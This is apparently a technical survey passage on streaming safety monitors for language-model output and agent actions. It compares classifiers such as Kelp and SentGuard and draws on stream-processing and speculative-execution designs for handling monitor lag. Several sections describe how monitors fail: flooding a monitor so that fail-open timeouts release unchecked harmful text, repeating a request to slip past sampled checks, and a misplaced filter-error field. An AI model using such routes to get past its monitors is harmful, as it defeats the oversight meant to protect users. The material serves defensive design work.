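The last column is calculated from the share read and the average number of tokens saved by stopping. StreamSafe's 4.8% is based on the average over all five sets. The share of the answer read varies almost sixfold, but SentGuard needs about 20 tokens in every set, so the percentage mostly reflects how long the answers are. Saying that a monitor stops after "18% of the answer" therefore gives little idea of how much text users are exposed to unless the answer's length is known.

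SentGuard's buffer withholds each sentence while it is being checked, so an average first alarm at sentence 2.58 means that the application has already released about 1.6 sentences. The version trained only on complete answers would have released nearly eight. Each of those sentences had passed its own check, so even a monitor that releases only verified text can release the beginning of a harmful answer before raising an alarm.

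### Kelp: reading the model's internal activations

While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers for each token, called hidden states, from which it predicts the next one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, attached a small classifier to these states. Kelp has 20 million parameters and leaves the model itself unchanged. It compresses the states from a middle layer and uses them to update a running memory of the risk:

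new memory = (1 − *z*) × old memory + *z* × new evidence

The weight *z* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the evidence. Strong signs of harm raise it, so they quickly replace the old memory, while ambiguous text leaves the memory mostly intact. Kelp also extrapolates the memory along its latest change to anticipate rising risk, but with a step size of 1/2048 this can hardly affect the result.

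Training Kelp requires only one label per answer. The training pushes the verdicts on the first ten tokens towards "safe" and those on the last ten towards the answer's label. In between, it penalises frequent changes and any fall in the harm score. This method assumes that answers start safely. The researchers checked this and found the first harmful word among the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of samples, though for those answers the training encourages a late alarm.

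On Li and colleagues' dataset, Kelp caught 99.1% of harmful answers and flagged 3.6% of safe ones, compared with 97.2% and 2.3% for SCM. Both used the same test set and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so the comparison is fair. Part of the difference arises because Kelp stops at the first alarm, while SCM stops only after four.

Kelp is fast because the model has already done most of the computing. Writing 1,024 tokens took 22.68 seconds without Kelp and 23.10 seconds with it, an increase of about 0.4 milliseconds per token. In another test, Kelp reduced the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0%. However, the researchers replaced the whole of every flagged answer with a refusal, which an application can't do once a reader has seen part of it.

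Only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states, so a customer of a hosted model can't add Kelp. How well the classifier works also depends on which model wrote its training answers. For Qwen3-8B, answers from the closely related Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as its own, but answers from Llama 3.1 worked noticeably worse.

*AERIC* (2026) takes the same approach with only 387 trainable parameters. Its monitor predicts whether harm will begin within the next 16 tokens. A second score makes an alarm less likely when the text looks like safe, supportive advice, and a third measures how far the answer has drifted from safe answers to the same prompt.

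### Comparing the four designs

| Monitor | Reads | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers flagged | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM, 7B | Each token | 97.2% | 2.3% | Not reported |
| StreamGuard, 8B | Each token | 95.1% | 4.5%, on a different test set | 9.5 ms |
| SentGuard, 4B | Each sentence | 90.5% within two sentences | 7.4% | 36 ms |
| Kelp, 20M | Hidden states at each token | 99.1% | 3.6% | 0.42 ms |

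Only SCM and Kelp can be ranked against each other from this table, because the other figures come from different test sets, hardware and definitions of success. Qwen3Guard-Stream's results, for example, vary widely between tests. Its eight-billion-parameter version was on time for 89.9% of answers in StreamGuard's test. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it caught 92% of harmful answers within two sentences on Safe-RLHF but only 53% on WildGuardTest.

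*AERIC* reports a rate of 11% for the four-billion-parameter version within 64 tokens, but that test used harmful requests without labelling the answers. The low rate may mean that the monitor missed harm or that some answers contained none.

### How often verdicts flip

None of these papers reports how often a verdict flips from "unsafe" to "safe" as the text grows, but some of their results set a minimum for that rate.

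Kelp flagged 3.57% of safe answers at some token but only 1.97% at the last token, so it flagged 1.6% of safe answers and later withdrew the flag. The same subtraction gives 0.7% for harmful answers. In a test set of roughly 1,600 safe and 1,300 harmful answers, that is about 26 flags withdrawn correctly and nine withdrawn wrongly. Kelp may have changed its verdicts more often than this, because the subtraction misses verdicts that changed and then changed back.

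The Qwen2.5 classifier trained on complete answers was far less stable. It raised at least ten alarms on 36.8% of safe answers, but flagged only 6.7% of all safe answers once they were complete. So the monitor would have stopped at least 30% of safe answers early, even though the same classifier would have cleared them at the end.

Kelp's special training accounts for much of its stability. On answers to prompts from WildGuard, a version with the memory but ordinary training scored an F1 of 0.84 when only the last verdict counted and 0.51 when any alarm counted. With the special training, the scores were 0.85 and 0.83.

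Training that penalises a falling harm score also makes the classifier slower to withdraw an alarm when later text changes the meaning, as in the warning about drain cleaners. This makes no difference to a monitor that stops at the first alarm, because it would never process the warning. But a monitor that only labels the text for a human reviewer would benefit from a classifier that can reverse its verdict.

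### Requiring more than one alarm

A monitor can filter out brief errors by waiting for more than one alarm. Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two unsafe predictions in a row, and *Predict, Don't React* applied the same rule to StreamGuard. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of tokens and the errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags both tokens in a given consecutive pair is 0.0025%.

| Stopping rule | Safe 400-token answers stopped | Safe 2,000-token answers stopped |
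|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| Four alarms in total | 14% | 99% |
| Two alarms in a row | 1% | 5% |

A total count works poorly on long answers because isolated errors keep adding up. An operator could avoid this by, for instance, counting only the alarms within the last 50 tokens.

Real errors are probably correlated, though. A word that misleads the classifier at one token will probably mislead it again at the next, so the second alarm adds little information. The Qwen2.5 classifier still stopped 37% of safe answers after waiting for ten alarms, which suggests that errors often persist. None of the papers compares the two-in-a-row rule with a single alarm, but Li and colleagues varied SCM's total count, *k*. As *k* rose from 1 to 10, precision increased from about 0.84 to 0.98 while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

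The lag added by waiting for more alarms depends on the unit the monitor judges. At 80 tokens a second, waiting for a second token-level alarm adds 12.5 milliseconds, while SentGuard would have to wait for another whole sentence. In SCM's training data, about 70% of the words in a harmful sentence are labeled harmful, assuming that harmful and harmless sentences are equally long. A perfect classifier would therefore need to read about six words of a harmful sentence to count four harmful ones, and about 14 to count ten.

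*AERIC* smooths the score itself with a moving average:

new average = 0.3 × current score + 0.7 × old average

If the score jumps and stays high, the average covers 51% of the jump after two tokens and 92% after seven. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3, it would take 22 tokens to cover 90%. *AERIC* found that the weight made little difference to accuracy, but it measured accuracy from the average at the end of complete answers, which can't reveal a delay of a few tokens.

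### From late detection to false alarms

An early verdict is partly a prediction, and some predictions will be wrong. StreamGuard's tests show the trade directly. The researchers retrained it with different ways of combining the harm scores of the 16 sampled continuations:

| Training target | On time | Late | Missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 16 scores | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
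| Average | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Highest of the 16 scores | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

Moving from the lowest score to the average raised the share of alarms that arrived on time by 10 percentage points and barely increased false alarms. Moving from the average to the highest raised that share by only 2.5 points and increased false alarms by half. *AERIC* shows a similar trade-off in its calibration data for Qwen3-8B. The monitor caught 90% of harmful continuations within 16 tokens when the false-alarm limit was 10%, and 77% when the limit was 5%.

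False alarms matter more in practice than these rates suggest, because most answers are safe. In Mishra and colleagues' data, only 3.66% of answers were harmful, although about half of the prompts were labeled malicious. At that rate, a monitor that catches 95% of harmful answers and flags 5% of safe ones would correctly stop 348 out of 10,000 answers and wrongly stop 482. If only one answer in a thousand were harmful, it would correctly stop nine or ten and wrongly stop 500.

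An operator also can't easily tell which stops were mistakes. If StreamGuard stops an answer after "first you must", the model never writes the rest, which might have been a refusal. The operator could let the model finish a sample of stopped answers out of the user's sight and have people judge them. Without such a check, the operator would learn of some false alarms from user complaints but couldn't tell correct stops from mistaken ones in the logs.

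What to do after an early alarm depends on how much harm a few more words could cause. *AERIC* suggests that, instead of stopping, a system could ask a clarifying question, switch to a safer response policy or send the case to a person. An application could also start holding text back when a classifier forecasts harm, and stop only if a later check confirms it. A false alarm would then pause the answer instead of ending it.

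Rules that can be stated exactly don't require this compromise. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a filter whose streamed output is equivalent to what the same filter would release after buffering. The guarantee covers only a narrow declared policy, and the filter doesn't handle paraphrases, so an application might use it alongside a classifier.

### What the latency figures leave out

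A monitor that runs in parallel with the model has to keep up with it. *Predict, Don't React* expresses this as a ratio:

ρ = time per verdict ÷ time per token

If ρ, the time per verdict divided by the time per token, is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token on average. If it is between 1 and 2, about one more token gets out first. On NVIDIA H100 processors, the largest StreamGuard model took 9.5 milliseconds per verdict. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 9.8 milliseconds per token, so ρ was 0.97. The 70-billion-parameter version took 99.2 milliseconds per token, so ρ was 0.10.

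A ratio of 0.97 leaves almost no margin. If one verdict in ten took twice as long on a busier machine, the average verdict time would rise to 10.45 milliseconds, and the monitor would fall 0.65 milliseconds further behind with each token. After 1,000 tokens, it would be 650 milliseconds, or about 66 tokens, behind. The formula also measures delay only from when the verdict is available, so it excludes any time the monitor spends waiting for more context or a second alarm.

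Measurements from different setups are hard to combine. *AERIC* reports that Qwen3Guard-Stream, with four billion parameters, increased the average time for a short answer by 79%. That figure includes the monitor's computing time on the same processor as the model. If the monitor and the model ran in parallel on separate hardware, a monitor that took 79% as long as the model would keep pace on average. AERIC's own monitor added 2.3%. Guardrails built for complete answers added 159% and 217% when they were called every eight tokens.

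Averages are also not enough to choose a timeout, which depends on the slowest verdicts. *AERIC* is the only one of these papers to report a measure of slow cases. On one set of 32 prompts, answers monitored by Qwen3Guard-Stream took 2.15 seconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 2.59 seconds. Without a monitor, the figures were 1.21 and 1.44 seconds. With only 32 prompts, the 95th percentile depends on the slowest two or three answers. The timings also cover whole answers, so a high figure may reflect a long text rather than a slow verdict. To set a timeout that 99.9% of verdicts will meet, an operator needs thousands of individual verdict timings, taken on the operator's own hardware at the busiest time of day.

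## The Borealis stream processor: what to do when checking falls behind

Borealis, a research stream processor that MIT, Brown University and Brandeis University built in the 2000s, makes developers state in advance how much extra delay they can accept when data stops arriving. If an input fails, Borealis waits up to that limit, continues with whatever data it has, marks the results as tentative, and corrects them later. Balazinska, Balakrishnan and colleagues call this protocol Delay, Process, and Correct in *Fault-Tolerance in the Borealis Distributed Stream Processing System*, an extended version of a 2005 paper.

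The limit applies to delay on top of normal processing. If a program usually takes 200 milliseconds and the developer allows 100 more, new results should arrive within 300. The right limit depends on the use. When part of a network's security monitoring becomes unreachable, the remaining data may still expose an attack, so an administrator might wait a few seconds for better alerts but not much longer. For pipeline monitoring, where an alert sends out a technician, a couple of minutes may be acceptable. A developer who can't use tentative results at all can set the limit to infinity.

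### Delay, Process, and Correct

Borealis normally adds boundary records, which work as watermarks, to each stream. It keeps sending them even when there is no data, so a machine can tell a quiet input from a broken one. When the boundary records stop, the protocol runs as follows.

1. **Switch.** Borealis runs every step of a program on at least two machines. A machine that loses an input looks for a healthy copy of the sender. If it tests its senders every 100 milliseconds, it receives data from the new one within about 140 milliseconds of the failure.
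2. **Delay.** If no healthy copy exists, the machine stops processing and waits, up to its limit. A failure that ends within the limit causes only delay.
3. **Process.** When the limit expires, the machine saves a checkpoint and processes the inputs it still has. It marks the results as tentative, and so does every later step that uses them.
4. **Correct.** Once the missing data is available, the machine returns to its checkpoint and reprocesses everything since then. It sends an undo record with the number of the last result that still stands, then the corrected results, marked stable, and finally a record that ends the correction. Meanwhile, another copy keeps producing tentative results from new data.

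An undo record with the number 2, for example, withdraws every result after the second.

Balazinska and colleagues tested the protocol by disconnecting one of three input streams for between two and 60 seconds, with a delay limit of three seconds. The slowest new result took 2.2 seconds in the two-second failure and 2.8 seconds in all the longer ones, so the length of the failure hardly affected the delay. In other tests, where two failures overlapped or one began during the recovery from another, Borealis still corrected every tentative result and did not duplicate any stable ones.

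They also tested whether a machine should keep delaying each new record during a long failure. On a single pair of machines, this reduced the number of tentative results by roughly the delay limit times the input rate, which is 13,500 records for a three-second limit and 4,500 records a second. In a chain of four pairs, the benefit almost disappeared when the failure lasted 60 seconds, but the delays still added up along the chain.

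Waiting once, at the start of the failure, worked better. With a total limit of eight seconds for four steps, Balazinska and colleagues let each step wait 6.5 seconds rather than two, and kept the rest as a margin for queues. All four steps stopped receiving boundaries at the same moment, so they waited simultaneously and their delays didn't accumulate. A five-second failure then produced no tentative results.

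For a monitored application, this suggests holding text for the full limit when verdicts first stop and then choosing another response, instead of delaying every chunk by half a second for the rest of the outage. The monitor should also report its progress often. When Balazinska and colleagues raised the interval between boundaries from 10 to 500 milliseconds, average latency rose from 13 to 269 milliseconds, even without a failure.

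Two of the protocol's assumptions fit monitors badly. The first is that every step is deterministic, meaning that the same records in the same order always give the same result. Monitors based on language models may not be deterministic, so a "correction" could be just a different guess. The second is that every machine can keep up with its normal input. Correction can begin once a broken connection heals, but a monitor that is too slow for its stream can't begin correcting until the stream slows down or ends. Borealis treats overload as a separate problem. Brown University lists a load shedder, which drops records when processors can't keep up, alongside the fault-tolerance module.

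### The arithmetic of falling behind

Take the monitor from the first section that judges 60 tokens a second while the model writes 80. After a minute, the model has written 4,800 tokens and the monitor has judged 3,600, which leaves

(80 − 60) × 60 = 1,200 tokens

unjudged. The verdict watermark stands at a token that the model wrote 15 seconds ago. The newest token has a longer wait, because the monitor needs 1,200 ÷ 60 = 20 seconds to reach it. After an hour, the wait would be 20 minutes.

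On a 160-token answer, the same monitor's lag would do little harm. The model finishes in two seconds with 40 tokens unjudged, and the last verdict comes two-thirds of a second later. Tests on short answers can therefore hide a capacity shortage that becomes serious when an agent runs for an hour.

A monitor that many answers share can also cause long delays before it reaches full capacity. The simplest queueing model has one monitor, an unlimited queue and chunks judged in order of arrival. Chunks arrive independently at random, and the time per check follows an exponential distribution. Once the queue has settled, the delay from a chunk's arrival to its verdict is also exponential, with

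mean delay = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

99th percentile = ln(100) × mean delay ≈ 4.6 × mean delay

For a monitor that can judge 100 chunks a second, this gives:

| Chunks arriving per second | Mean delay | 99th percentile | Verdicts that take over 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 ms | 230 ms | 0.005% |
| 95 | 200 ms | 921 ms | 8% |
| 99 | 1 s | 4.6 s | 61% |

A model that writes 80 tokens a second produces eight ten-token chunks a second. Ten simultaneous answers therefore send the monitor 80 chunks a second, the load in the first row of the table. Two more answers raise the mean delay to 250 milliseconds. With a thirteenth, the queue grows for as long as all thirteen continue.

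Delays in real monitors will differ from these figures in both directions. If every check took exactly ten milliseconds, the mean delays would be 30, 105 and 505 milliseconds. Graphics processors can check several chunks together, which raises capacity under load, but real traffic comes in bursts, which lengthen queues. The last row also applies to a load that has held steady for many minutes, because a queue this close to capacity settles slowly.

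The backlog also drains slowly. Suppose a monitor can check 100 chunks a second, and 120 a second arrive for 30 seconds, leaving a backlog of 600. If traffic then falls to 80 a second, the monitor clears the backlog in another 30 seconds. At 95 a second it needs two minutes, and at 99 it needs ten. An operator who looks only at current traffic would think the problem had ended well before the verdicts were on time again.

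### Slowing the model

The possible responses to overload differ in what they do to the verdict watermark and in what the consumer needs to know.

| Response | Verdict watermark | What the consumer must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the model | Stays within a fixed distance of the newest text | Only that the output is slower |
| Check a sample | Keeps up, but passes text that nobody judged | Which stretches the monitor skipped |
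| Use a cheaper monitor | Keeps up | Which monitor gave each verdict, and whether a better verdict will follow |
| Fail open | Stops, or passes unjudged text if the application gives up on the verdict | That the text is unchecked |
| Fail closed | Stops, and released text stops with it | That the output is incomplete, and whether a violation or a fault is the reason |

Borealis uses backpressure, which means slowing the source to match a slower step, only as a last resort. During a long failure, its machines must store records for the later correction, and some programs could never recover if they lost any. When the storage for such a program fills up, the machine stops accepting input, the machines before it fill up too, and eventually the original sources discard data. For programs in which each record matters only for a limited time, Borealis can keep running through a failure of any length,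 but it corrects only a recent window, such as the last hour.

Backpressure suits language models better than sensors. A model can pause because the rest of its answer doesn't exist yet, whereas a sensor can't postpone the events it measures. If the model slows from 80 tokens a second to the monitor's 60, a 4,800-token answer takes 80 seconds instead of 60, and the monitor keeps up. The application can also let the model run ahead by a set number of unjudged tokens. If that limit were 160, the model would reach it after eight seconds and then slow to the monitor's speed.

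On a shared monitor, the necessary slowdown can be so small that few readers would notice it. If a monitor can handle 12.5 answers at once, thirteen answers exceed its capacity by 4%, so each model would have to slow from 80 tokens a second to about 77. If each answer may have at most two chunks waiting for a verdict, the queue can never exceed 26 chunks, or about 260 milliseconds of work.

A paused answer still occupies memory on the machine that runs the model, so a service with many paused answers can accept fewer new requests. Pausing also works only if the monitor is slow but still running. If the monitor has crashed, the model pauses indefinitely and the application has in effect failed closed.

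### Checking only part of the output

Load shedding means dropping records to remove excess load. Aurora, the engine that runs on each Borealis machine, compares the estimated load with its capacity. When the load is too high, Aurora inserts steps that discard records, and it removes those steps when the load falls. *Load Shedding in a Data Stream Manager* (Cherniack, Stonebraker and colleagues, 2003) describes two kinds of drop. A random drop discards a fixed percentage of records, and a semantic drop discards the least useful ones. In one example, the user values high readings more than low ones, so Aurora removes 20% of the records by discarding all values below 25.

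Aurora also chooses where to drop data. Dropping early saves more processing, but if several programs use the same stream, an early drop harms all of them. Aurora looks for the place that loses the least usefulness per unit of processor time saved. It lists these drops in advance for different levels of overload, so it only has to look up the right entry when an overload comes. In the tests, random drops chosen this way lost less usefulness than limiting what entered the system, and semantic drops lost less than random ones.

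Load shedding reduces the delay of verdicts without necessarily reducing the rate at which the monitor produces them. Tatbul and Zdonik (2006), in *Window-aware Load Shedding for Aggregation Queries over Data Streams*, give an example in which one record arrives every second and each takes two seconds to process. Without shedding, the delay grows from two seconds to three, then four, and keeps growing. If the system discards every other record, it still produces a result every two seconds, but the delay stays at two. An overloaded monitor likewise judges 60 tokens a second whether or not it skips any. If it skips none, it eventually reaches all the text, but skipped text never gets a verdict.

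The reliability of a monitor's verdicts depends on what it skips as well as how much. Tatbul and Zdonik give the example of a program that averages readings in groups of three, so that 30, 15, 30, 20, 10 and 30 produce averages of 25 and 20. Discarding half the readings at random can leave 15 from the first group and 20 and 10 from the second, which makes both averages 15 and therefore wrong. If the system discards the whole first group instead, it delivers only the second average, 20, which is correct. Similarly, a monitor can skip whole answers. If it skipped every fourth token instead, it might miss the "not" in "do not mix these", and its verdict on the remaining tokens would be unreliable.

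The verdict watermark can correctly move past skipped text, because no verdict on that text will ever come. In the 60-to-80 example, a consumer who treats everything below the watermark as cleared would be wrong about a quarter of the text. The application therefore has to send a list of the skipped stretches along with the watermark. It can also limit their length, as Tatbul and Zdonik do. If no more than *B* results in a row may be missing, the system must deliver at least one in every *B* + 1.

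A missing stock average is a smaller problem than a missed violation, and stock prices don't try to avoid the sample. If the monitor judges a random 75% of answers, someone who makes the same harmful request five times has a

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

chance of getting at least one unjudged answer. Checking the riskiest answers first, as in a semantic drop, should do better against ordinary traffic. But it needs a quick way to estimate risk, and an attacker who learns the method can write requests that look harmless to it. It would be sensible to judge some low-risk answers at random as well.

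### Switching to a cheaper monitor

A smaller classifier that judges everything may catch more than a better one that judges a sample. If the better monitor catches 95% of violations in the answers it reads and has time for 75% of them, it catches

0.95 × 0.75 ≈ 71%

of all violations. A cheaper monitor that keeps up and catches 80% would therefore be an improvement, though it might also raise more false alarms. The operator should measure this in advance and keep the cheaper monitor loaded, because starting it in the middle of an overload takes time.

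In Borealis's terms, the cheaper monitor's "safe" would be a tentative verdict, and the better monitor could issue a stable one when traffic falls. The application would keep two watermarks, one for each kind of verdict. A program that drafts text could rely on the tentative watermark, while one that makes payments could wait for the stable one. If the application published only one watermark without identifying the monitor behind it, consumers couldn't tell that the checking had become weaker.

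### Failing open and failing closed

An application that can't wait any longer must either release the text or stop. Azure releases it unfiltered, as described earlier. Microsoft's sample of such a response has the HTTP status code 200, which means success, and the finish reason "length", which a filtered answer also has when it reaches its maximum length. Only an error object with the code `content_filter_error` shows that the filter didn't run.

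The error can also appear in a different field from the one named in the documentation. In a forum post about Microsoft's content filter, a user shows an unfiltered response from January 2025. The user had set up a list of blocked terms to catch a Cantonese word for wrist-cutting. Azure blocked the word in a prompt but let it through in an answer, with the finish reason "stop". Microsoft's documentation tells developers to look for the error in `content_filter_results`, but in this response that field was empty and the error was in `content_filter_result`. A program that followed the documentation would have found no error and treated the answer as filtered.

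The title of the post describes the error as constant, so overload is an unlikely cause. The cause makes no difference to the consumer, because the answer was unfiltered either way. A careful client should check both fields and treat an answer as filtered only if it contains actual filter results.

AWS's guide to streaming with Bedrock specifies neither a timeout nor what happens when a guardrail can't keep up. A stalled scan would presumably hold the text in synchronous mode and let everything through in asynchronous mode. Neither Microsoft's page nor AWS's guide covers throttling, in which a service rejects requests above a set rate. Customers who need to know what happens would have to test it. Those who call Bedrock's guardrail separately, through ApplyGuardrail, can set their own timeout and decide what happens when it expires.

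An application that stops waiting for a verdict must also decide what to do with the unfinished check. Leaving it in the queue delays newer checks, while cancelling it rules out a late flag. The application could instead move the check to a low-priority queue, where the monitor processes it when it has spare capacity, and still issue a correction if the text is flagged.

Failing closed protects the consumer from unjudged text, but stopping can also do harm. An agent might halt after taking a customer's payment but before placing the order. A user in an emergency might get half an answer. Attackers can also shut down the service just by overloading the monitor.

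The client needs to know why the output stopped. If the monitor was busy, the client can try again later, but retrying after a real violation only adds load. Another user on Microsoft's forum page describes long research tasks that sometimes ended as "incomplete", with the content filter given as the reason. The same file and topic worked at other times, and the user found no way to tell whether the prompt or the output had triggered the filter.

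An application could fail open for text that a person reads, with a visible note that the text is unchecked, and fail closed for commands and payments.

### When load and danger rise together

Load shedding in stream processors is designed for temporary bursts. Tatbul and Zdonik regard lasting overload as a sign that the system has too little capacity. For a safety monitor, even a short burst can be dangerous, because the busiest minutes may also contain the most violations.

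Sometimes dangerous text causes the overload. Many monitors could save money by running a fast check on everything and a slow one on whatever looks suspicious. Suppose the fast check takes eight milliseconds, the slow one takes another 100, and 2% of chunks need both. The average is

8 + 0.02 × 100 = 10 milliseconds

which gives a capacity of 100 chunks a second. If the suspicious share rises to 10%, the average becomes 18 milliseconds and capacity falls to about 56. With 80 chunks arriving every second, the monitor had capacity to spare before the change and now falls 24 chunks further behind each second, although traffic hasn't increased at all.

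Failing open then makes the problem much worse. Assume that the application releases any chunk whose verdict takes more than 500 milliseconds. In the queueing model, with 80 chunks a second and one violation per 1,000 chunks, about one violation every three days gets out because its verdict is late. If arrivals rise to 99 a second and violations to five per 1,000, the number is

99 × 0.005 × 0.61 ≈ 0.3 per second

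or nearly 1,100 an hour. Traffic has risen by only a quarter and the violation rate fivefold. Almost all of the increase comes from the timeout. The model overstates the effect if the surge is too short for the queue to settle, but the direction is clear. A monthly figure such as "99% of output checked" would reveal little about it, since most of the unchecked 1% might come from the few hours of an attack.

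An attacker can also create the surge. Two or three extra answers of ordinary speed are enough to raise this monitor's load from 80 chunks a second to 99, and their content can be harmless. A large service has far more capacity, but the attacker still has to fill only the part that is normally spare. Giving each customer a separate queue would keep a flood from delaying other customers' verdicts. But if the application fails open, an attacker could still overload their own queue and get a harmful answer out unchecked. Separate queues therefore work best with backpressure, so that customers who flood the monitor slow down only their own answers.

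## The Speck system: letting a program run on while its effects are held back

Borealis releases tentative results and corrects them later, which helps only if the people who received them can still change course. A system can also let a program continue but hold back its results until the check finishes. In *Parallelizing Security Checks on Commodity Hardware* (2008), Nightingale, Peek and colleagues described Speck ("speculative parallel check"), which does this for ordinary Linux programs. They built it to catch viruses and software attacks, so applying it to AI agents is an inference, except where the newer systems below have done something similar.

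A thorough security check that ran inline could slow a program tenfold or more, so the group had to choose between delay and risk, as the developer of a monitored application does.

### How Speck runs ahead

Speck combines four mechanisms.

1. It divides the program's run into epochs of 25 to 50 milliseconds. At the start of each epoch it copies the program's state to another processor core, where the copy repeats the same stretch with the security check switched on.
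2. The original continues without the check. This is speculation, because its work will count only if the check passes. Speck logs whatever the program receives from outside, such as the contents of a file, and feeds the same data to the copy so that both follow the same path.
3. The operating system keeps the effects contained. A file that the program writes to becomes speculative as well, and the system keeps an undo log for it. Output to the screen or the network goes into a buffer. If the program attempts something that the system can neither track nor buffer, it has to wait until every check up to that point has passed.
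4. When an epoch passes its check, the system releases the buffered output. When an epoch fails, the system rolls back every file and every other program that depended on the compromised one.

Speck terminates the compromised program, since an inline check would probably have done the same. It therefore doesn't need a checkpoint to restart the program from. An agent's user would usually want the agent to resume from just before the mistake, so a system for agents has to save its state at intervals.

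Because the original program runs ahead of its checks, Speck can start checking one epoch before it has finished checking the previous one, so several cores can run checks at once. The speedups below compare Speck with the same check run inline, not with an unchecked program.

| Check | Test program | Speedup on 4 cores | Speedup on 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan memory for a 16-byte secret | Video player | 4 | 7.5 |
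| Scan files for 148,000 virus signatures | Simulated mail server | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Trace untrusted data through memory (taint analysis) | Video player | 1.6 | 2 |

The memory scan gained the most because each check is independent of the others. Taint analysis gained the least because each check needs the results of all earlier ones, so part of the work has to run in sequence. The virus scan did worse on the larger machine, and Nightingale and colleagues suspect the cores were competing for access to memory. The eight-core tests ran without the speculation layer, which didn't support that machine's version of Linux. The layer's overhead is usually a few percent or less, so the eight-core figures are probably close to those for the complete system, which only the four-core tests covered.

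The same difference applies to language-model monitors. A monitor like SentGuard, which rereads the whole text each time, doesn't need its own earlier verdicts, so several copies could judge different points in parallel. A monitor like Kelp has to go through the text in order because it carries a running memory of the risk.

### The output commit rule

Speck relies on a rule known as output commit: nothing leaves the system until everything it depends on is confirmed. For a monitored agent, the rule could read:

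release the effect of step *n* only if the verdict watermark has reached *n* and no verdict up to *n* is a flag

The agent may work ahead of the watermark, but the effects of that work are held back until the watermark catches up. The lag then measures how much work the agent might have to discard, rather than the consumer's exposure.

An operating system can track what an effect depends on because programs influence each other through files and messages. It is much harder to tell which earlier text influenced a language model's next action, since anything in its context might have. It is safest to assume that each effect depends on every earlier step, which is why the rule above uses the watermark.

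### Sorting actions by how they can be reversed

Holding back every action would make the agent as slow as an inline check, so the developer has to decide which actions can go ahead. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort them by whether the system can delay them and whether it can undo them. Their classes fit the following scheme:

| Kind of action | Example | While the verdict is pending | If the monitor objects |
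|---|---|---|---|
| Confined to a workspace | Editing a private copy of a file | Work in the copy | Discard the copy |
| Can be undone | Changing a database entry | Save the old value, then act | Restore the old value |
| Can only be compensated | Booking a hotel with a cancellation fee | Act if the fee is acceptable | Cancel and pay the fee |
| Cannot be reversed | Sending an email | Hold the action | Delete it from the queue |

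*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a true undo. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A log of changes may meet only the first condition.

Few tools meet all three. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call, and 333 of them changed nothing. Of the other 203, only 31 were fully restorable and 115 were irreversible. These labels are drafts, but they suggest that developers should not count on being able to undo a tool's changes.

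### Ten steps and a four-second verdict

Suppose an agent takes ten steps of one second each, and the monitor needs four seconds for each verdict. Step 5 sends an email, step 10 makes a payment that the agent can't reverse, and the other eight edit files in a private workspace. If every step waits for its verdict, the waiting takes

10 × 4 = 40 seconds

and the task takes 50. If only the email and the payment wait, the waiting takes

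2 × 4 = 8 seconds

and the task takes 18. The email still has the protection of all five verdicts, because the monitor started on the first four while the agent was working.

Running ahead saves this time only if the monitor can judge several steps at once. A monitor that judges one step at a time delivers its fifth verdict at second 20, so the email, which was ready at second 4, waits 16 seconds. The payment then waits another 16 seconds, which brings the total wait to 32 seconds instead of eight.

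*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured the time saved on agents' tasks. Its system runs later steps while a verifier checks an earlier one, and rolls the later steps back if the verifier changes the result. The verifiers look for wrong answers, not violations. On three benchmarks, the average time until the agent finished fell by 51 to 63%, but the time until the verified answer was ready fell by only 22, 31 and 49%. A consumer who must wait for the verdict gets only the smaller saving. In the slowest 1% of cases on a mathematics benchmark, that saving was about 5%.

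The price is wasted work. In a simplified version of Ro and colleagues' formula, where *m* is the chance that the verifier agrees with the original output,

expected waste = (1 − *m*) × cost of the steps run ahead

If a monitor passes 98% of steps and the agent runs four steps ahead, the expected waste is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 steps per verdict. Speculation therefore wastes little work when flags are rare, whether or not the flags are correct.

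For some tasks, Sherlock keeps the later work if the corrected output closely resembles the original, as measured by overlapping words. This shortcut would be dangerous in a safety monitor, because "Send the file to Ann" and "Send the file to everyone" overlap almost completely but have very different consequences. Ro and colleagues found such measures no better than chance for code and mathematics, so they always roll back for those tasks.

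A result computed ahead of time can also be out of date by the time the agent needs it. *AOSpec* (2026) runs speculative actions in isolated copies of the agent's environment and keeps a result only if both the action and its starting state match what the agent eventually requests. *Speculative Actions* (2025) limits speculation to steps that a system can run in a copy, undo by restoring a snapshot, or repair afterwards, for example with a refund.

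### Transactions for agents

Databases group changes into transactions, so that either all the changes in a transaction take effect or none do. Atomix applies this to agents. In its main example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The bookings go through immediately because the agent can cancel them. Atomix holds the email and reports it to the agent only as queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and deletes the email.

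Atomix decides when to commit by a rule that Mohammadi and colleagues adapted from stream-processing watermarks, so this part of the analogy comes from a source. Every transaction has a logical timestamp, and every resource, such as a customer's order, has a "frontier" that moves forward once all earlier work on it has finished. A transaction commits only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ timestamp of the transaction, for every resource *r* it has read or changed

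This keeps two agents from overwriting each other's work, but it doesn't test whether the work is safe. For that, the developer can attach a check to Atomix that runs just before the commit, which is where a safety monitor would go.

The group tested whether transactions that the system later aborted could still send emails. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes of an abort, including a failed tool, a timeout and a veto by the final check.

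| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Act at once and compensate afterwards | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email labelled as reversible | 300 |

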